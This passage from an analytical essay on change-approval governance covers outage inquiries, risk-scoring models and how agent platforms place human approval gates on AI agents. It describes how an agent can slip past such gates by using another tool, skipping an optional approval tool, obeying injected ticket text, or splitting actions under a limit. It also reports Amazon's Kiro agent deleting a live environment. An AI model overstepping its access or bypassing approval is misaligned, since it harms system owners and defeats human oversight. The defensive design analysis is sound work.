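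In the same tickets, major changes accounted for 2,600 of the 13,767 incidents, or 19%. Even if the boards had stopped every bad major change, about 11,200 incidents would still have followed changes of other types. Some of those were presumably trivial, but the FCA doesn't break down severity by type of change. Still, a board can only judge the changes it receives, so a company that wants fewer incidents has to look at how it sorts changes as well as how the board votes.

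### Older governance, smaller releases and DevOps

Some of the FCA's findings support formal control. Firms whose governance arrangements for technology change were more than a year old had proportionally fewer change incidents than firms with newer ones. The FCA concluded that robust governance can help reduce incidents.

That goes further than the evidence, because the age of an arrangement isn't the same as its strength. Most firms had arrangements between six months and a year old. A firm that has had a run of bad changes is likely to rewrite its procedures, and would then appear in the data with new governance and many failures. This could make old arrangements look better than they are, just as adding control after trouble could make boards look worse than they are in the DevOps surveys.

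The evidence on DevOps also doesn't fit the surveys well. Of the firms, 84% used DevOps methods somewhere, but only 13% used them for all their software. Firms that described more of their development as DevOps had a slightly higher change failure rate. The FCA drew no firm conclusion because the sample was too small. That seems right, since one or two unusual firms out of 23 could produce a slight difference in either direction.

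However, firms that made smaller and more frequent releases did better, as did firms that automated their deployments. DevOps is supposed to bring both practices. Perhaps some firms that said they used DevOps had not fully adopted them, since workshop participants said that firms often applied DevOps inconsistently.

The result for small releases may partly reflect how changes are counted, as with the grouped releases in the previous section. The FCA's "change success rate" is a composite that includes incidents per change, their severity and their duration. A firm that divides the same work into more changes has fewer incidents per change, even if its customers notice no improvement. Firms with frequent releases also had less old technology, which the FCA separately linked to fewer failures.

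The FCA also criticised peer review, the usual replacement for the board. It found that firms still relied heavily on peer review and manual testing, and warned that people make mistakes in both. It reports no separate failure rate for peer-reviewed changes, so we can't tell from the tickets whether peer reviewers catch more problems than a board does.

Outside suppliers carried out over 30% of the development work in the sample, and most firms didn't track changes made by third parties, so some of these changes may never reach an approval gate.

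### Rogers, 2022: a risk rating that fell with each success

Outage inquiries can show how a particular bad change got through an approval gate, which ticket counts can't. But inquiries start from a known failure, so they don't show how often the same arrangement works.

On 8 July 2022, the Canadian company Rogers lost its mobile, home phone and internet services across the country for about 26 hours. The outage affected more than 12 million customers, many of whom couldn't call 911. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a report for Canada's telecommunications regulator, traces the outage to a change that Rogers had rated as low risk.

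Rogers was upgrading its core network, which carries traffic for all its services, and had reached the sixth of seven phases. A filter limited how much routing information the network's distribution routers passed to its core routers. At 4:43 in the morning, staff deleted the filter while tidying up the distribution routers' configuration files. The distribution routers then sent the core routers more information than they could process. The core routers had no limit on how much they would accept, and within two minutes they began to fail.

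Rogers had rated the first change in the series as high risk and later ones as medium. By the sixth phase, the rating was low because the company's risk algorithm took the success of earlier phases into account. With a low rating, the change didn't need additional scrutiny, higher-level approval or a laboratory test. No senior engineer reviewed the deletion, because the procedure didn't require it.

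It isn't foolish to count past successes. A company that has replaced the same part 500 times without trouble has learned something about the 501st replacement. Five successes teach much less. If each phase had a 20% chance of failing, all five would still succeed about a third of the time:

$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33$$

So even if the phases had been identical, Rogers couldn't have told a safe procedure from a rather dangerous one. They weren't identical, and a successful change to one part of a configuration is poor evidence that removing a filter from another part is safe. Any rating that improves with a good record has this weakness, including the team success score in ServiceNow's software.

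Xona Partners considered the low rating out of line with industry practice, which is to treat changes of this kind as high risk and test them in a laboratory first. A high rating would probably have improved the odds of preventing the outage, but a laboratory test helps only if the laboratory contains enough of the real network for the flood to appear. Rogers's change process also included an audit of configuration settings, which covered this change but failed to flag the deletion.

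Rogers has since replaced the algorithm. According to Xona Partners, the new one would have rated the change that caused the outage as high risk, because the change would have fallen into a "restricted" category that requires stricter audits and approvals. This is weak evidence that the new algorithm works well, since it was designed after the outage and an algorithm that rated every change as high risk would pass the same test. The published report redacts the algorithm's workings, so outsiders can't tell how many harmless changes it would also delay. Xona Partners cautions that only use will show how good it is.

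Approvers can also control how many changes happen at once. Rogers made several changes in the same maintenance window that night. When the network failed, staff first suspected the wrong change and focused on reversing it. They needed about 14 hours to find the real cause, partly because they had lost access to the routers' error logs. Even an approver who missed the deleted filter could have shortened the search by allowing fewer changes in that window.

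### Optus, 2025: an urgent change with no impact

People, rather than an algorithm like the one at Rogers, produced the wrong rating at the Australian company Optus. On 18 September 2025, a firewall upgrade blocked most emergency calls in part of the Optus network for almost 14 hours. ChannelNews' *Optus Outsourcing Blamed For Loss of Control In Deadly Triple Zero Outage* reports that the failure has been linked to two deaths. That December, Optus published an independent review it had commissioned from Kerry Schott, a former director of Australia's national broadband company.

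Optus had asked Nokia, the contractor that ran much of its network, to upgrade 18 firewalls. The first 15 upgrades succeeded (Surfing Complexity, *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus*, 2025). According to an account by the trade publication CommsDay, reproduced by TelSoc, none of the six earlier upgrades to this type of firewall had involved isolating the equipment from the network. For the next one, an Optus engineer had doubts about the procedure and decided to isolate the equipment "to err on the side of caution". Isolation is safe only if someone first diverts the traffic to another route. Optus's change request to Nokia didn't clearly ask for this, and RNZ (2025) reported that the review found Optus had given its contractor incorrect instructions.

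Nokia then chose a 2022 procedure that left out the diversion. According to an Optus statement quoted in iTnews' *Optus fast-tracks network operations insourcing from Nokia*, three Nokia employees reviewed the choice and none noticed the omission. All three worked from the same incomplete document, so their reviews were far from independent.

Nokia classed the change as urgent and as having "no impact". Optus's configuration database, the register of its equipment, listed the firewall as low risk. According to CommsDay, these classifications let the change bypass a deeper engineering review and scrutiny by the senior change advisory board. The urgent classification is hard to understand, since preparation had begun on 5 August, six weeks before the work.

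The inquiry can't establish whether the board would have caught the error. The board members would have read the same change request that misled the three reviewers, but somebody might have asked why this firewall needed isolating when the previous six hadn't. Asking that didn't require knowing about the missing step. The FCA likewise couldn't establish what would have happened if the rejected changes had gone ahead.

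When the engineers isolated the equipment just after midnight, ordinary calls soon connected by another path, but only 150 of the 605 emergency calls attempted during the outage got through. Alerts began within minutes. Nokia's staff correctly assumed that the planned work had caused them, but wrongly assumed that they were harmless. An approved change gives people a ready explanation for odd signals, and at Optus this delayed the discovery of a fault that the change itself had caused. Engineers also missed a rise in call failures shown by a check after the work. Once Optus told Nokia to reconnect the equipment, service returned within minutes. The change was easy to reverse, but being able to reverse a change offers little protection until someone notices the problem.

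Schott blamed a lack of care and a failure to follow procedure. Surfing Complexity, a blog about software failures, disputes this, pointing out that the engineer who did the work followed the selected and peer-reviewed procedure exactly as written. It also criticises the review for listing the wrong classifications as mistakes without examining why they made sense to the people who chose them.

If engineers select "urgent" because normal approval takes too long, another layer of approval will give them more reason to do so. If the form makes "no impact" the natural answer for a type of firewall that normally needs no diversion, the company should change the form. If the register is out of date, neither more approval nor a better form will help, because any rule that relies on the register will repeat its error. Information Age's *Optus staff may face termination over fatal triple zero outage*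 reports that the company's chairman promised financial penalties and dismissals "in appropriate cases". That may be just, but it gives the people who know why the errors happened little encouragement to explain them.

Days after the outage, Optus halted all changes to its network while it reviewed its procedures, as reported in iTnews' *Optus initiates change freeze on "network system"*. A freeze stops every change, including harmful ones wrongly rated as low risk. It also stops every safe change, and no company can keep it up for long.

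### Choosing which changes to stop

Between a freeze and a board that never sees the dangerous change, a company can try to predict which changes need attention. If *s* is the share of bad changes that the company selects for review, and *c* is the share of those that reviewers then stop, the catch rate of the whole arrangement is

$$s \times c$$

If a company sends its board only one in five of its bad changes, a board that catches 80% of the bad changes it sees will catch 16% of the total. Improving the board can't raise that share above 20%. At Rogers and Optus, the senior approvers' judgement made no difference because the change never reached them.

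The FCA's figures give a rough idea of how well firms select changes by hand. Major changes made up about 7% of the total and led to 19% of the incidents, or 13% if the higher count of incidents is right. A random 7% of changes would have led to about 7% of the incidents. The firms did better than chance, but most incidents came from changes they hadn't considered major.

Meta, which owns Facebook, has tried to do better with statistical models. The company restricts code changes at times when a failure would be especially damaging, such as weekends, when few engineers are available, and the busy days around Black Friday. At first its release team decided which changes could go ahead, but there were eventually too many to handle this way. Later, experts listed the parts of the code they thought risky, and Meta froze any change that touched them. The list needed constant upkeep, and Meta froze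 even harmless changes, such as edits to a comment, if the file was on the list.

*Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes the scoring models that Meta developed to replace such lists. A model scores each code change by how likely it is to cause a serious incident that affects users. Meta then gates the riskiest 5%, 10% or 50%, depending on how cautious it wants to be.

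The model in use at the time was a logistic regression, a standard statistical method that estimates a probability from a weighted sum of features. Its features included how much code the change altered, how many files it touched, whether those files had caused serious incidents before, whether they belonged to a critical service, and how many changes the author had made. Abreu and colleagues compared this model, which didn't read the code, with language models that read the change's title, test plan and altered lines.

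The models' training data covered about 855,000 past changes from one part of Meta, of which 1,981 had caused serious incidents. The test data covered 181,052 later changes, made between July and October 2023, of which 305 had caused such incidents. Because the test changes came later, the models could not learn in advance from the incidents they had to predict. Meta's specialists investigate each serious incident to find its cause, so the labels are probably more accurate than in most research of this kind, which has to guess the faulty change from the later repair.

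| Share of changes gated | Incidents captured by lot | By the regression | By the best language model | Changes gated per incident captured, best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% | 113 |
| 10% | 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% | 140 |
| 50% | 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% | 335 |

When 10% of changes were held up, the best language model captured more than four times as many serious incidents as random selection would, and about 1.5 times as many as the regression. The advantage nearly disappears at 50%. Returns also diminish, since going from 10% to 50% captures about 141 more incidents but requires the company to hold up another 72,400 changes.

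As the last column shows, even a good model mostly stops harmless work, because only one change in about 590 caused a serious incident. At the 5% setting, more than 99% of the changes the model holds up wouldn't have caused one. Engineers may soon treat the warnings as a formality, and the model's accuracy will then matter less than whether they have the patience to check each warning.

The language models did well only after Meta trained them on its own record of which changes had caused incidents. Before that training, they captured fewer incidents than the regression at every setting. Relevant training mattered more than size. The best model had 13 billion parameters and had also been trained on past code changes, and it beat a 34-billion-parameter model that had not. It also beat the regression used in a second part of Meta, whose changes it hadn't been trained on, capturing 39.4% of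 160 serious incidents at the 10% setting compared with the regression's 26.3%.

### What it means to capture an incident

In these results, a model captures an incident if it would have gated the change that caused it. The share of incidents captured corresponds to *s* in the formula above. Abreu and colleagues didn't measure *c*, the share of captured changes that somebody would then have stopped or repaired. If *c* were one half, gating 10% of changes would prevent about 21% of serious incidents, not 42%.

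An engineer at Meta whose change is gated can alter it until its score drops, wait until the freeze ends, or ask managers for an exception. Waiting doesn't remove a fault. If she releases a faulty change on Monday instead of Saturday, the same incident happens, though more people are at their desks to deal with it. Altering the change to lower its score may not remove the fault either. The regression uses the number of files and the amount of code, so splitting a faulty change in two might lower the score enough to pass while leaving the fault in place.

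The test data also leave out any changes that Meta's other checks had already stopped. Meta reviews and tests code before releasing it, and the 305 changes that caused incidents had passed those checks. The regression may also have distorted the comparison. Meta had used it for more than nine months by the time of the paper, and if it was already gating changes during the test period, some of the incidents it prevented are missing from the record, which makes it look worse than it is. This is the same selective labels problem that arises when measuring a loan officer's decisions.

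Abreu and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The data come from a single company, and the models may get worse as its software changes. They judged the models only on captured incidents. They did not measure whether serious incidents became rarer or how much of engineers' time the gates took, which is what a company would most want to know before copying the method.

*Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026), a more recent study from Amazon's streaming service Prime Video, reports much higher accuracy. It also addresses freezes, which at Prime Video block every change during live events, although only about 5% of changes historically cause incidents. When the model was tested on 2024 data not used to train it, 92.6% of the changes it flagged were bad, and it flagged 78.8% of all the bad ones. At those rates, if 50 of 1,000 changes were bad, it would flag about 43 changes,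 of which 39 would be bad. At Meta, by contrast, fewer than one in 100 gated changes caused a serious incident.

Bad changes were about 30 times as common at Prime Video, which must explain part of the gap. The share of bad changes in the test data could explain more of it, because the 92.6% holds in daily work only if bad changes were as rare in the test as they are in practice. If half of the test changes had been bad, the same model would flag about 99 of every 1,000 changes in daily work, and 60 of those would be harmless.

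In the example, a freeze blocks all 50 bad changes, while the Prime Video study's model would clear about 11 of them to go live during a broadcast. The study's suggestion that the model could shrink freezes "without compromising safety" is therefore too generous, though smaller freezes may well be worth the added risk. The study's proposed next step is to run the model alongside live events without letting it decide anything, which is the right way to find out.

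Neither study shows that a risk score would have prevented the Rogers or Optus outage. Meta's regression uses a label for critical services, and a wrong label could make the score wrong, just as the register misled Optus. A model that reads the change itself could perhaps recognise a deleted filter, but it would need training examples. Meta had nearly 2,000 serious incidents to use. The firms in the FCA's sample averaged 80 customer-facing change incidents a year, and a telephone company may have one nationwide outage in a decade. Basing a score on the author's record is also a problem with AI agents, since an agent can make thousands of small changes successfully in a few weeks and then attempt something it has never done.

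For rare and severe failures, a fixed rule is easier to justify than a prediction. Rogers could have required a laboratory test and senior approval for any change to routing filters in its core network, however well the earlier phases had gone. A company can still use a risk score for other changes, and follow the stricter rating when both a rule and a score apply.

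## How agent platforms reuse the old approval steps, 2025 and 2026

A rule that every change to a core router needs senior approval protects the network only if something enforces it. An AI agent receives its rules as text, which a language model usually but not always follows. The protection therefore depends on which software stops the work and whether the agent can get around it.

Agent platforms put the approval step in one of three places. It can be part of the process model, so that the engine doesn't run the next step until someone has answered. It can be part of the tool or system the agent acts on, which then holds back the action regardless of what the agent intended. Or it can be a separate tool that the agent uses when it judges that its instructions require approval. Vendors call all three "human in the loop", although an approval tool can't stop an agent that doesn't use it.

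### Approval in the process model

Camunda now lets an agent work inside a BPMN process through the ad-hoc sub-process, an element that groups activities without a fixed order. Simpson writes in *Camunda Releases Agentic Orchestration for the Enterprise* that version 8.7 added the element to Camunda's engine, and that an agent can run the tasks inside it in any order, repeat them or skip them. *Towards Modeling Human-Agentic Collaborative Workflows* (2024) proposes extending BPMN for work shared by people and agents, whereas Camunda uses an existing BPMN element.

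Each task in the sub-process is a tool. Camunda sends the language model a goal and a list of tools with their descriptions. The model replies with tool calls, the engine runs them, and the results go back to the model. This repeats until the model requests no more tools or reaches a limit, which is ten model calls by default in Camunda's *AI Agent Task connector*.

Including a user task among these tools doesn't by itself create an approval gate. In *Intelligent by Design*, Johnson builds an agent that delivers messages. It can post to Slack, send an email or choose a user task called "Ask an Expert" when it lacks an address or is unsure of the tone. Nobody has to approve the messages, and the agent can send them without consulting the expert if it thinks it has all the information it needs.

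To build a gate, the developer must put the user task before the action. Camunda's *Add tools to an AI agent* does this for an agent that sends email. The tool is a short flow that starts with a user task, then reaches a gateway that leads to either sending the email or recording the refusal. The language model is given only the first element. Once the model selects the tool, the engine runs the rest of the flow, so the agent can't send the email without going through the user task. The gate works as long as no other tool can send email.

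The example has a pitfall similar to the missing branch in OASIS's employee-of-the-month process. The gateway reads a field named "approved", which the user task fills in. The printed setting fixes this field at "true", although a table below it shows "false" after a refusal. The setting presumably illustrates only an approval, but a developer who copied it literally would build a gate that lets everything through. Camunda also returns a standard success message to the model if a tool finishes without a result, so if the flow didn't record a refusal, the agent would treat the email as sent.

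A developer who wants a person to approve all tool calls can draw the whole loop in the diagram, with an approval step between the agent and its tools. Johnson (2025), in *Designing AI Agents in Camunda*, recommends this for regulated industries but warns that it takes more modelling and can run more slowly. Camunda's *AI Agent connector* calls it the most complex configuration and, for most uses, recommends a simpler one that runs the loop automatically. The simpler configuration can still have user tasks inside individual tools, but a tool added later has no approval step unless someone remembers to add one. An approval step in an explicit loop would also cover new tools.

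UiPath, which makes automation software, has a process engine called Maestro. The approval pattern in UiPath's *Common implementation scenarios* starts with an automated task that prepares the data, followed by a user task and then a gateway labelled "approved?". Maestro can also start an agent and wait for it to finish, so an agent can prepare the data, but it can't decide whether a person reviews its work.

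However, a step that looks like human approval in the diagram could be a second agent. According to UiPath's *User task*, the menu that creates a task for an employee also offers "Start and wait for agent", so an auditor would have to check the step's setting.

Oracle's *Keep humans in control of AI-generated content* describes a similar step for workflows that produce text. A node halts the workflow until a reviewer approves, rejects or comments, or until the node times out. The company using the workflow has to decide what happens after a time-out, because if the workflow goes on to publish the text, it does so without anyone's approval.

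### Approval at the tool

A rule attached to a tool applies to every call an agent makes to that tool, including calls that a process model can't control because they don't pass through it. In UiPath's *Custom guardrails*, updated in April 2026, developers write conditions that the software tests against a tool's inputs before the tool runs or against its outputs afterwards. If all the conditions in a guardrail are true, the software can log the call, remove fields from it, block it or send it to a person. The test uses fixed logic, so a persuasive explanation from the agent doesn't change the result.

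For the firewall tool, a guardrail could send a call to a person whenever the source address is "any". A guardrail applies only when all its conditions are true, which is easy to get wrong here. If the developer put "source is any" and "destination is the database" in one guardrail, a rule that opened the payroll server to every address would pass. Two separate guardrails would catch any rule that allows every source address and any rule that touches the database.

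In ServiceNow, an administrator who adds a tool to an agent can select supervised mode, which makes the tool wait for a person's approval. AWS writes its three tiers of agent actions as machine-readable policies and recommends enforcing them at a gateway between the agent and its tools. The gateway applies the policies before the agent can act, so the company doesn't depend on people having read a document.

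Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent investigates and repairs cloud services. Microsoft's *Run modes* explains that the agent's mode determines whether it asks before acting, while its permissions determine whether it can reach a resource, and an action needs both. Microsoft suggests Review mode, in which a person approves each proposed action, for production systems and critical infrastructure. But incident response plans and scheduled tasks default to Autonomous mode, so a company that wants approval has to change the setting for each one. Separate policies can allow or deny an individual tool, or make the agent ask before using it.

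The approver may also be the person who gave the agent its task. In AWS's *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents*, an employee asks an agent for three days off, and the agent shows the request with buttons to confirm or reject it. The employee can catch a mistyped date or a question that the agent mistook for an instruction. But no second person reviews the request, so a bank couldn't use this step to separate the people who request changes from those who approve them. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends a separate approval workflow when reviewers have a distinct role.

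Requiring approval for one tool doesn't stop an agent that can do the same thing with another. If the agent can also run commands on a server that manages the firewall, it can add the rule there. The company can prevent this by setting the firewall to accept changes only from the account used by the tool that requires approval.

### Approval as a tool the agent may choose

Oracle's *Tutorial* starts with an agent that approves expenses under $50 and rejects larger ones, and changes it so that a manager decides on the larger ones. Oracle's *Add the Human Approval Tool to the AI Agent* gives the agent a Request Human Approval tool alongside its existing Auto Approve Expense Report tool. It then edits one sentence of the agent's guidelines, changing "reject the expense" to "get the manager's approval" for expenses above $50.

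Oracle's *Run and Test Human Approval in the AI Agent* describes a test with a claim for a $65 lamp. The language model reads the guidelines, determines that approval is needed and calls a tool that starts an approval workflow. The agent waits while the manager opens the task, adds a comment and selects Approve. The workflow then returns "APPROVE" to the agent, which concludes that it can approve the claim.

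The agent waits once it has called the tool, but the language model controls what happens before and after. The $50 limit is a sentence the model has to interpret. If the model misread $65 as $6.50, or if the claim said the manager had already agreed, it could call the auto-approval tool instead, and the claim would go through unless that tool checks the amount. The model also interprets the manager's answer, so a rejection takes effect only if the agent acts on it.

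If the agent requests approval for 95% of the bad claims that need it, and the manager catches 80% of the bad claims she sees, the formula from the previous section, *s* × *c*, gives an overall catch rate of 76% instead of 80%. The 95% may be optimistic for claims written to deceive the agent, because the deceptive text can also persuade the model to skip the manager. A skipped approval leaves no refusal or late answer in the log, so the claim looks like any other small expense until somebody compares its amount with the limit.

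In UiPath's *Escalations*, the developer writes a prompt that tells the agent when to involve a person, so the agent may fail to ask. But the developer can set each of the person's possible answers to continue or end the run, and the agent can't ignore a rejection that ends it.

| Where approval stands | What determines that approval is needed | If the agent doesn't ask | What acts on a refusal |
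|---|---|---|---|
| In the process model | The path the developer drew | The engine creates the user task anyway | A gateway |
| At the tool or target system | A rule or setting | The tool holds the call anyway | The tool or target system |
| Among the agent's tools | The language model, from its instructions | The action can go ahead | The language model, unless a refusal ends the run |

An approval tool is still useful for cases no rule anticipated, such as a receipt in a different employee's name. A company that needs a firm limit can keep the approval tool and also make the auto-approval tool refuse any amount above $50. The agent can then ask for help more often than the rule requires, but not less often.

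### Supervisors and change requests in ServiceNow

ServiceNow's agentic workflows are tasks that AI agents carry out on a record, such as finding the cause of an incident. According to ServiceNow's *In-product experience for agentic workflows*, a workflow that needs supervision can pause until someone answers a question or approves its next step. The "Supervised by" field names the person responsible. Others can read the question, but only the supervisor can answer, so the workflow may have to wait if the supervisor is on holiday. The answers can appear in the workflow's own history, so an auditor should check there as well as in the usual approvals table.

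Another feature, the approval assistant, works with that table directly. An employee can ask it in a chat window for her pending approvals, sorted by priority, and approve or reject each one with a button or a typed word. ServiceNow can also generate a checklist for the request from the company's own policies and help articles. This saves her from searching for the right page, but also lets her approve a change without opening the full request.

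ServiceNow doesn't appear to require its agents to raise a change request before they alter something. Its *Agentic AI in change management* lists workflows that help with the change process but don't oblige an agent to have a change request. ServiceNow's *IT Service Management AI agent collection create standard change request*, for example, recommends a template for a standard change and provides a link for creating the record of a normal or emergency change. A training exercise by Estéfano modifies a supplied workflow, which generates plans for resolving incidents, so that it also creates a change request automatically. Customers who want that step may therefore have to add it.

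A company can make change requests compulsory by limiting the agent's access. For example, it could block the agent's direct access to the firewall and give it a single tool that works only with an approved change request. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* distinguishes agents that run as the person who started them from agents with their own account, called an AI user. ServiceNow can narrow the roles an agent gets from a person, but not those of an AI user, so an administrator has to restrict that account itself.

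The choice of identity also affects the four-eyes rule. If an agent files a request under the engineer's identity, software that excludes the requester will stop her from approving it, but the log may make it look as if she wrote it. If the agent uses a separate account, the log shows that an agent acted, but the software no longer stops her from approving the request.

### One firewall rule by two routes

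The agent in the opening section is trying to add a firewall rule so that the order system can reach its database. In Camunda, the developer could build the firewall tool as a flow with a user task, a gateway and a step that changes the firewall. The language model supplies the source address, destination and port, and the engine saves them with the case. By default, Camunda also saves the agent's conversation with the model there.

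The manager's approval covers this one call, and she sees what the developer put on the form. Camunda's *Human in the loop* gives an example of a form with the call's actual parameters and a checkbox. On such a form, she would see both addresses and the port, but not the reason for the rule unless the developer added it.

When she approves, the engine follows the gateway to the firewall step. If that step uses the saved values, it makes exactly the change she saw, because the language model does not run between her approval and the change. The engine then sends the result to the model, which can check whether the order system has reconnected.

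If she refuses, Camunda's example returns an error to the model saying that the user didn't allow the call. The agent may give up, but it may also try again with a slightly different rule. Repeated requests weaken a gate. If three reviewers each catch 50% of bad requests and judge independently, the chance that all three refuse the same bad request is only 12.5%:

$$0.5^3 = 0.125$$

A single manager who remembers her refusal will do better than this, but a group that shares a queue may not. The refusal may also be missing from the messages the model receives. Camunda sends only the latest 20 by default, so late in a long run the model may propose a rule that someone refused an hour earlier. Ending the run after a refusal, as UiPath allows, would prevent the repeated proposal.

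A change request handles the same rule in different software. The agent files the request in ServiceNow with an implementation plan, a backout plan and a proposed time. ServiceNow creates approval records for the network team and, if the risk is high enough, for the board. The approvers read that the order system needs access to the database, that the change opens one port, and that deleting the rule will undo it. They approve this work for Sunday at 2:00.

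At that point they may have no tool call to approve. On Sunday, an engineer or an automatic step has to start the agent, and the model then writes the call from the plan. If the order system runs on two machines, the model might choose the wrong one or allow a whole range of addresses to cover both.

| | User task in the tool | Change request |
|---|---|---|
| What the software saves | The call's parameters, the state of the case and the conversation | The plans, dates, risk rating and approval records |
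| What the approver sees | A form, which can show the exact parameters | A description of the work, perhaps written by the agent |
| What the approval covers | One tool call | The described work within a set period |
| What runs afterwards | The saved call | A new call based on the plan |
| What follows a refusal | The model receives an error and may try again | The request returns to the New state |

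The user task controls the action more tightly. Unlike the manager's form, the change request shows other teams what is coming and lets ServiceNow check the date against other work. A company could use both without asking for approval twice. The request would contain the exact addresses and port, and the firewall tool would block any call that differed from the approved request.

### Hundreds of requests and approval in advance

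An agent that traces network faults can easily make 300 tool calls in a day, which would take a person ten hours to review at two minutes each. AWS warns that sending every action to a person leads to rubber-stamping, in which reviewers approve out of habit. Its guidance therefore lets agents read data without approval, requires one reviewer for low-risk changes and applies stricter approval to payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. If 270 of the 300 calls needed no approval, reviewing the other 30 would take an hour.

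Approval in advance works like a standard change. In what AWS calls a persistent trust grant, a reviewer approves a pattern once, and later matching actions proceed without review. AWS recommends tying each grant to a specific command, resource or form of parameters, recording it, and making it revocable. For riskier actions, it recommends that a person reconfirm the grant at set intervals or that the company not issue one. The narrow standard change suggested earlier for firewall rules, which covers one port between two named machines, would fit this advice.

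Camunda's example shows why it matters how a platform defines the class of operations that need no approval. Its gateway lets the agent read files without approval and sends other operations to a person. The gateway checks only the operation's name, so the agent could read a file of passwords without approval unless the file server restricts which folders it can open. Reading a file changes nothing, but the agent could later include the contents in an email.

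Atlassian, which sells software for IT support desks, instead lets an administrator choose for each type of request whether the agent acts alone or seeks approval from a team member, as described in *Execution modes in Request Resolver*. This is easy to manage, but requests of the same type can require different actions. For example, "I can't open the sales report" might require a restart, which is routine, or new access rights, which are not.

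Agents may also come to influence the change classes themselves. ServiceNow's *IT Service Management AI agent collection create standard change template proposal* describes a workflow that drafts new templates for standard changes. Under ServiceNow's usual process, the change management team still reviews each proposed template. That review deserves more time than the review of an ordinary change, because one careless approval can let through hundreds of changes that no one will read.

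### Justifications written by the agent

An agent's explanation of a change comes from the same model that chose it, so if the model misdiagnosed the fault, the explanation will probably repeat the mistake confidently. UiPath's agents fill in the fields that the approver reads, and ServiceNow's *IT Service Management AI agent collection Generate change request plans agentic workflow* describes an agent that writes the plans for a change request. If the approver also uses the approval assistant and its checklist, she may see little that a model didn't write or select.

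Deliberate deception is harder to notice. An attacker could put text in a support ticket that leads the agent to open a port and describe it as routine maintenance. AWS advises companies not to rely on risk ratings from a language model that has read the untrusted text behind a request, because the text could lead the model to rate a dangerous action as low risk. The final decision should follow fixed rules, with a model's rating as an additional input at most. Approvers have a similar reason to check the agent's explanation.

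She can do that only if the form contains something to check it against. AWS wants reviewers to see the data the agent relied on as well as its reasoning, with the main factors highlighted so they don't have to read raw logs. The form should take the parameters from the call itself, as Camunda's does. For the firewall rule, the software could add the registered owner of each address and a recent connection test.

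Oracle's *Create and Activate the Human Approval Integration* has the opposite fault, because it passes only the claimed amount to the approval workflow. The manager's form shows 65 but doesn't mention the lamp. She can only check whether 65 is an acceptable amount, which could be done without a manager.

### Changes between approval and action

An approved plan can turn into a different action even when nobody intends it. In AWS's leave-request example, the agent prepares the request and the application executes it, an arrangement called return of control. The employee can edit the details before execution. The agent checks that a request for three days fits within a balance of five, but if the employee then changes it to 100 days, that check no longer applies and only the leave system can reject the request. AWS therefore leaves the final validation to the application.

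The same principle applies when the agent changes the details of an approved plan. A person can approve a plan to reconnect the order system, and a guardrail on the firewall tool can then check each call against the addresses in that plan. Calls within the plan run immediately, and any other call goes back to the approver. The approver can still judge the repair as a whole, which is the main advantage of approving a plan.

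Even if the parameters stay the same, the network may change while the request awaits approval. In Camunda, the developer can add a step between the gateway and the firewall change to recheck the addresses. The engine runs this step automatically after the manager approves. A time limit also helps, and AWS recommends passing an unanswered request to another reviewer or, failing that, blocking the action.

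Cancelling the request as soon as the network changes would be better still. Camunda's simpler configuration can react to such events while the agent is working, but the explicit loop that Camunda recommends for intercepting tool calls can't. Johnson advises developers to handle time-outs and cancellations outside that loop.

Waiting for approval can also end the agent's run. On AWS's AgentCore service, an agent has to respond to regular checks that it is still working. If the developer's code blocks these responses while the agent waits for a reviewer, the service ends the session after 15 minutes. A conversation stored as a Camunda document can also expire. If approval comes after that, the engine might still add the firewall rule, but the agent would no longer have the record of why it requested the rule.

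### Small steps that add up

Under Oracle's $50 limit, an employee could claim ten items at $45 each and receive $450 without any manager seeing a claim, because each one is within the limit. An agent can accidentally avoid review in the same way when a gate checks each tool call separately, as in the earlier example of a firewall rule and a user account.

The products offer only partial remedies. UiPath's guardrails test the inputs and outputs of individual tools, so they don't by themselves keep a running total. Camunda's cap of ten model calls limits how long an agent can run, but a model can request several tools in one call, and three steps may be enough to do damage. AWS suggests including request frequency and recent anomalies in the risk rating. A company could use this to require a normal change request after, say, five approved changes to the same service in one day. But frequency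 is only an indirect sign of a large change, and the rule would also stop an agent that had restarted the same service six times.

Reviewing the combined result deals with the problem more directly. The agent could write all its proposed firewall rules and account changes to a file, and a later user task could show the approver how they would change the system. This follows UiPath's pattern of automated work, then a person, then a gateway. The agent would have to work without changing the live system, which is feasible for planned work but difficult for repairs, where it often has to try one step to learn what the next should be.

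## How approval has fared with changes made by AI, 2025 and 2026

Vendors' guides describe how to make an agent wait for approval, but not how many bad changes this prevents. The evidence so far comes from a disputed case at Amazon, a large survey, and records of code changes that people and AI tools submitted for review.

### Two disputed episodes at Amazon

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported on a December 2025 interruption at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. According to The Decoder's summary, four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, carry out some changes. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the set of resources the software ran in, and a system that customers use was down for 13 hours. In the article itself, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, employees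 said Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them. A change would normally have needed a second person's approval, but in this case and one other it didn't.

Amazon replied that the interruption affected only the service that shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer asked about it. It blamed a misconfigured role, the set of permissions attached to an account, and said the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It also said the claim that a second event had affected AWS was entirely false. Amazon told the Financial Times that by default Kiro asks for authorisation before acting, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

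The two sides disagree more about blame than about approval, since both describe an engineer who had broader access than the company intended. Kiro's default prompt goes to the engineer using the tool, so it wouldn't have required a second person's approval. Amazon's statement leaves open whether the engineer approved the deletion or never saw a prompt. Amazon is right that excessive permissions are dangerous with any tool, but an engineer with the same access might have chosen a less destructive repair than Kiro did.

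Amazon's remedies included "mandatory peer review for production access". Read literally, this requires a colleague to approve access to the live system, not each change made there. It would help against a misconfigured role, but an agent with properly approved access could still delete an environment. Requiring approval for the deletion itself might work better than most approval steps, since a reviewer can see the danger in a request to delete a live environment far more easily than in a wrong setting deep in a script.

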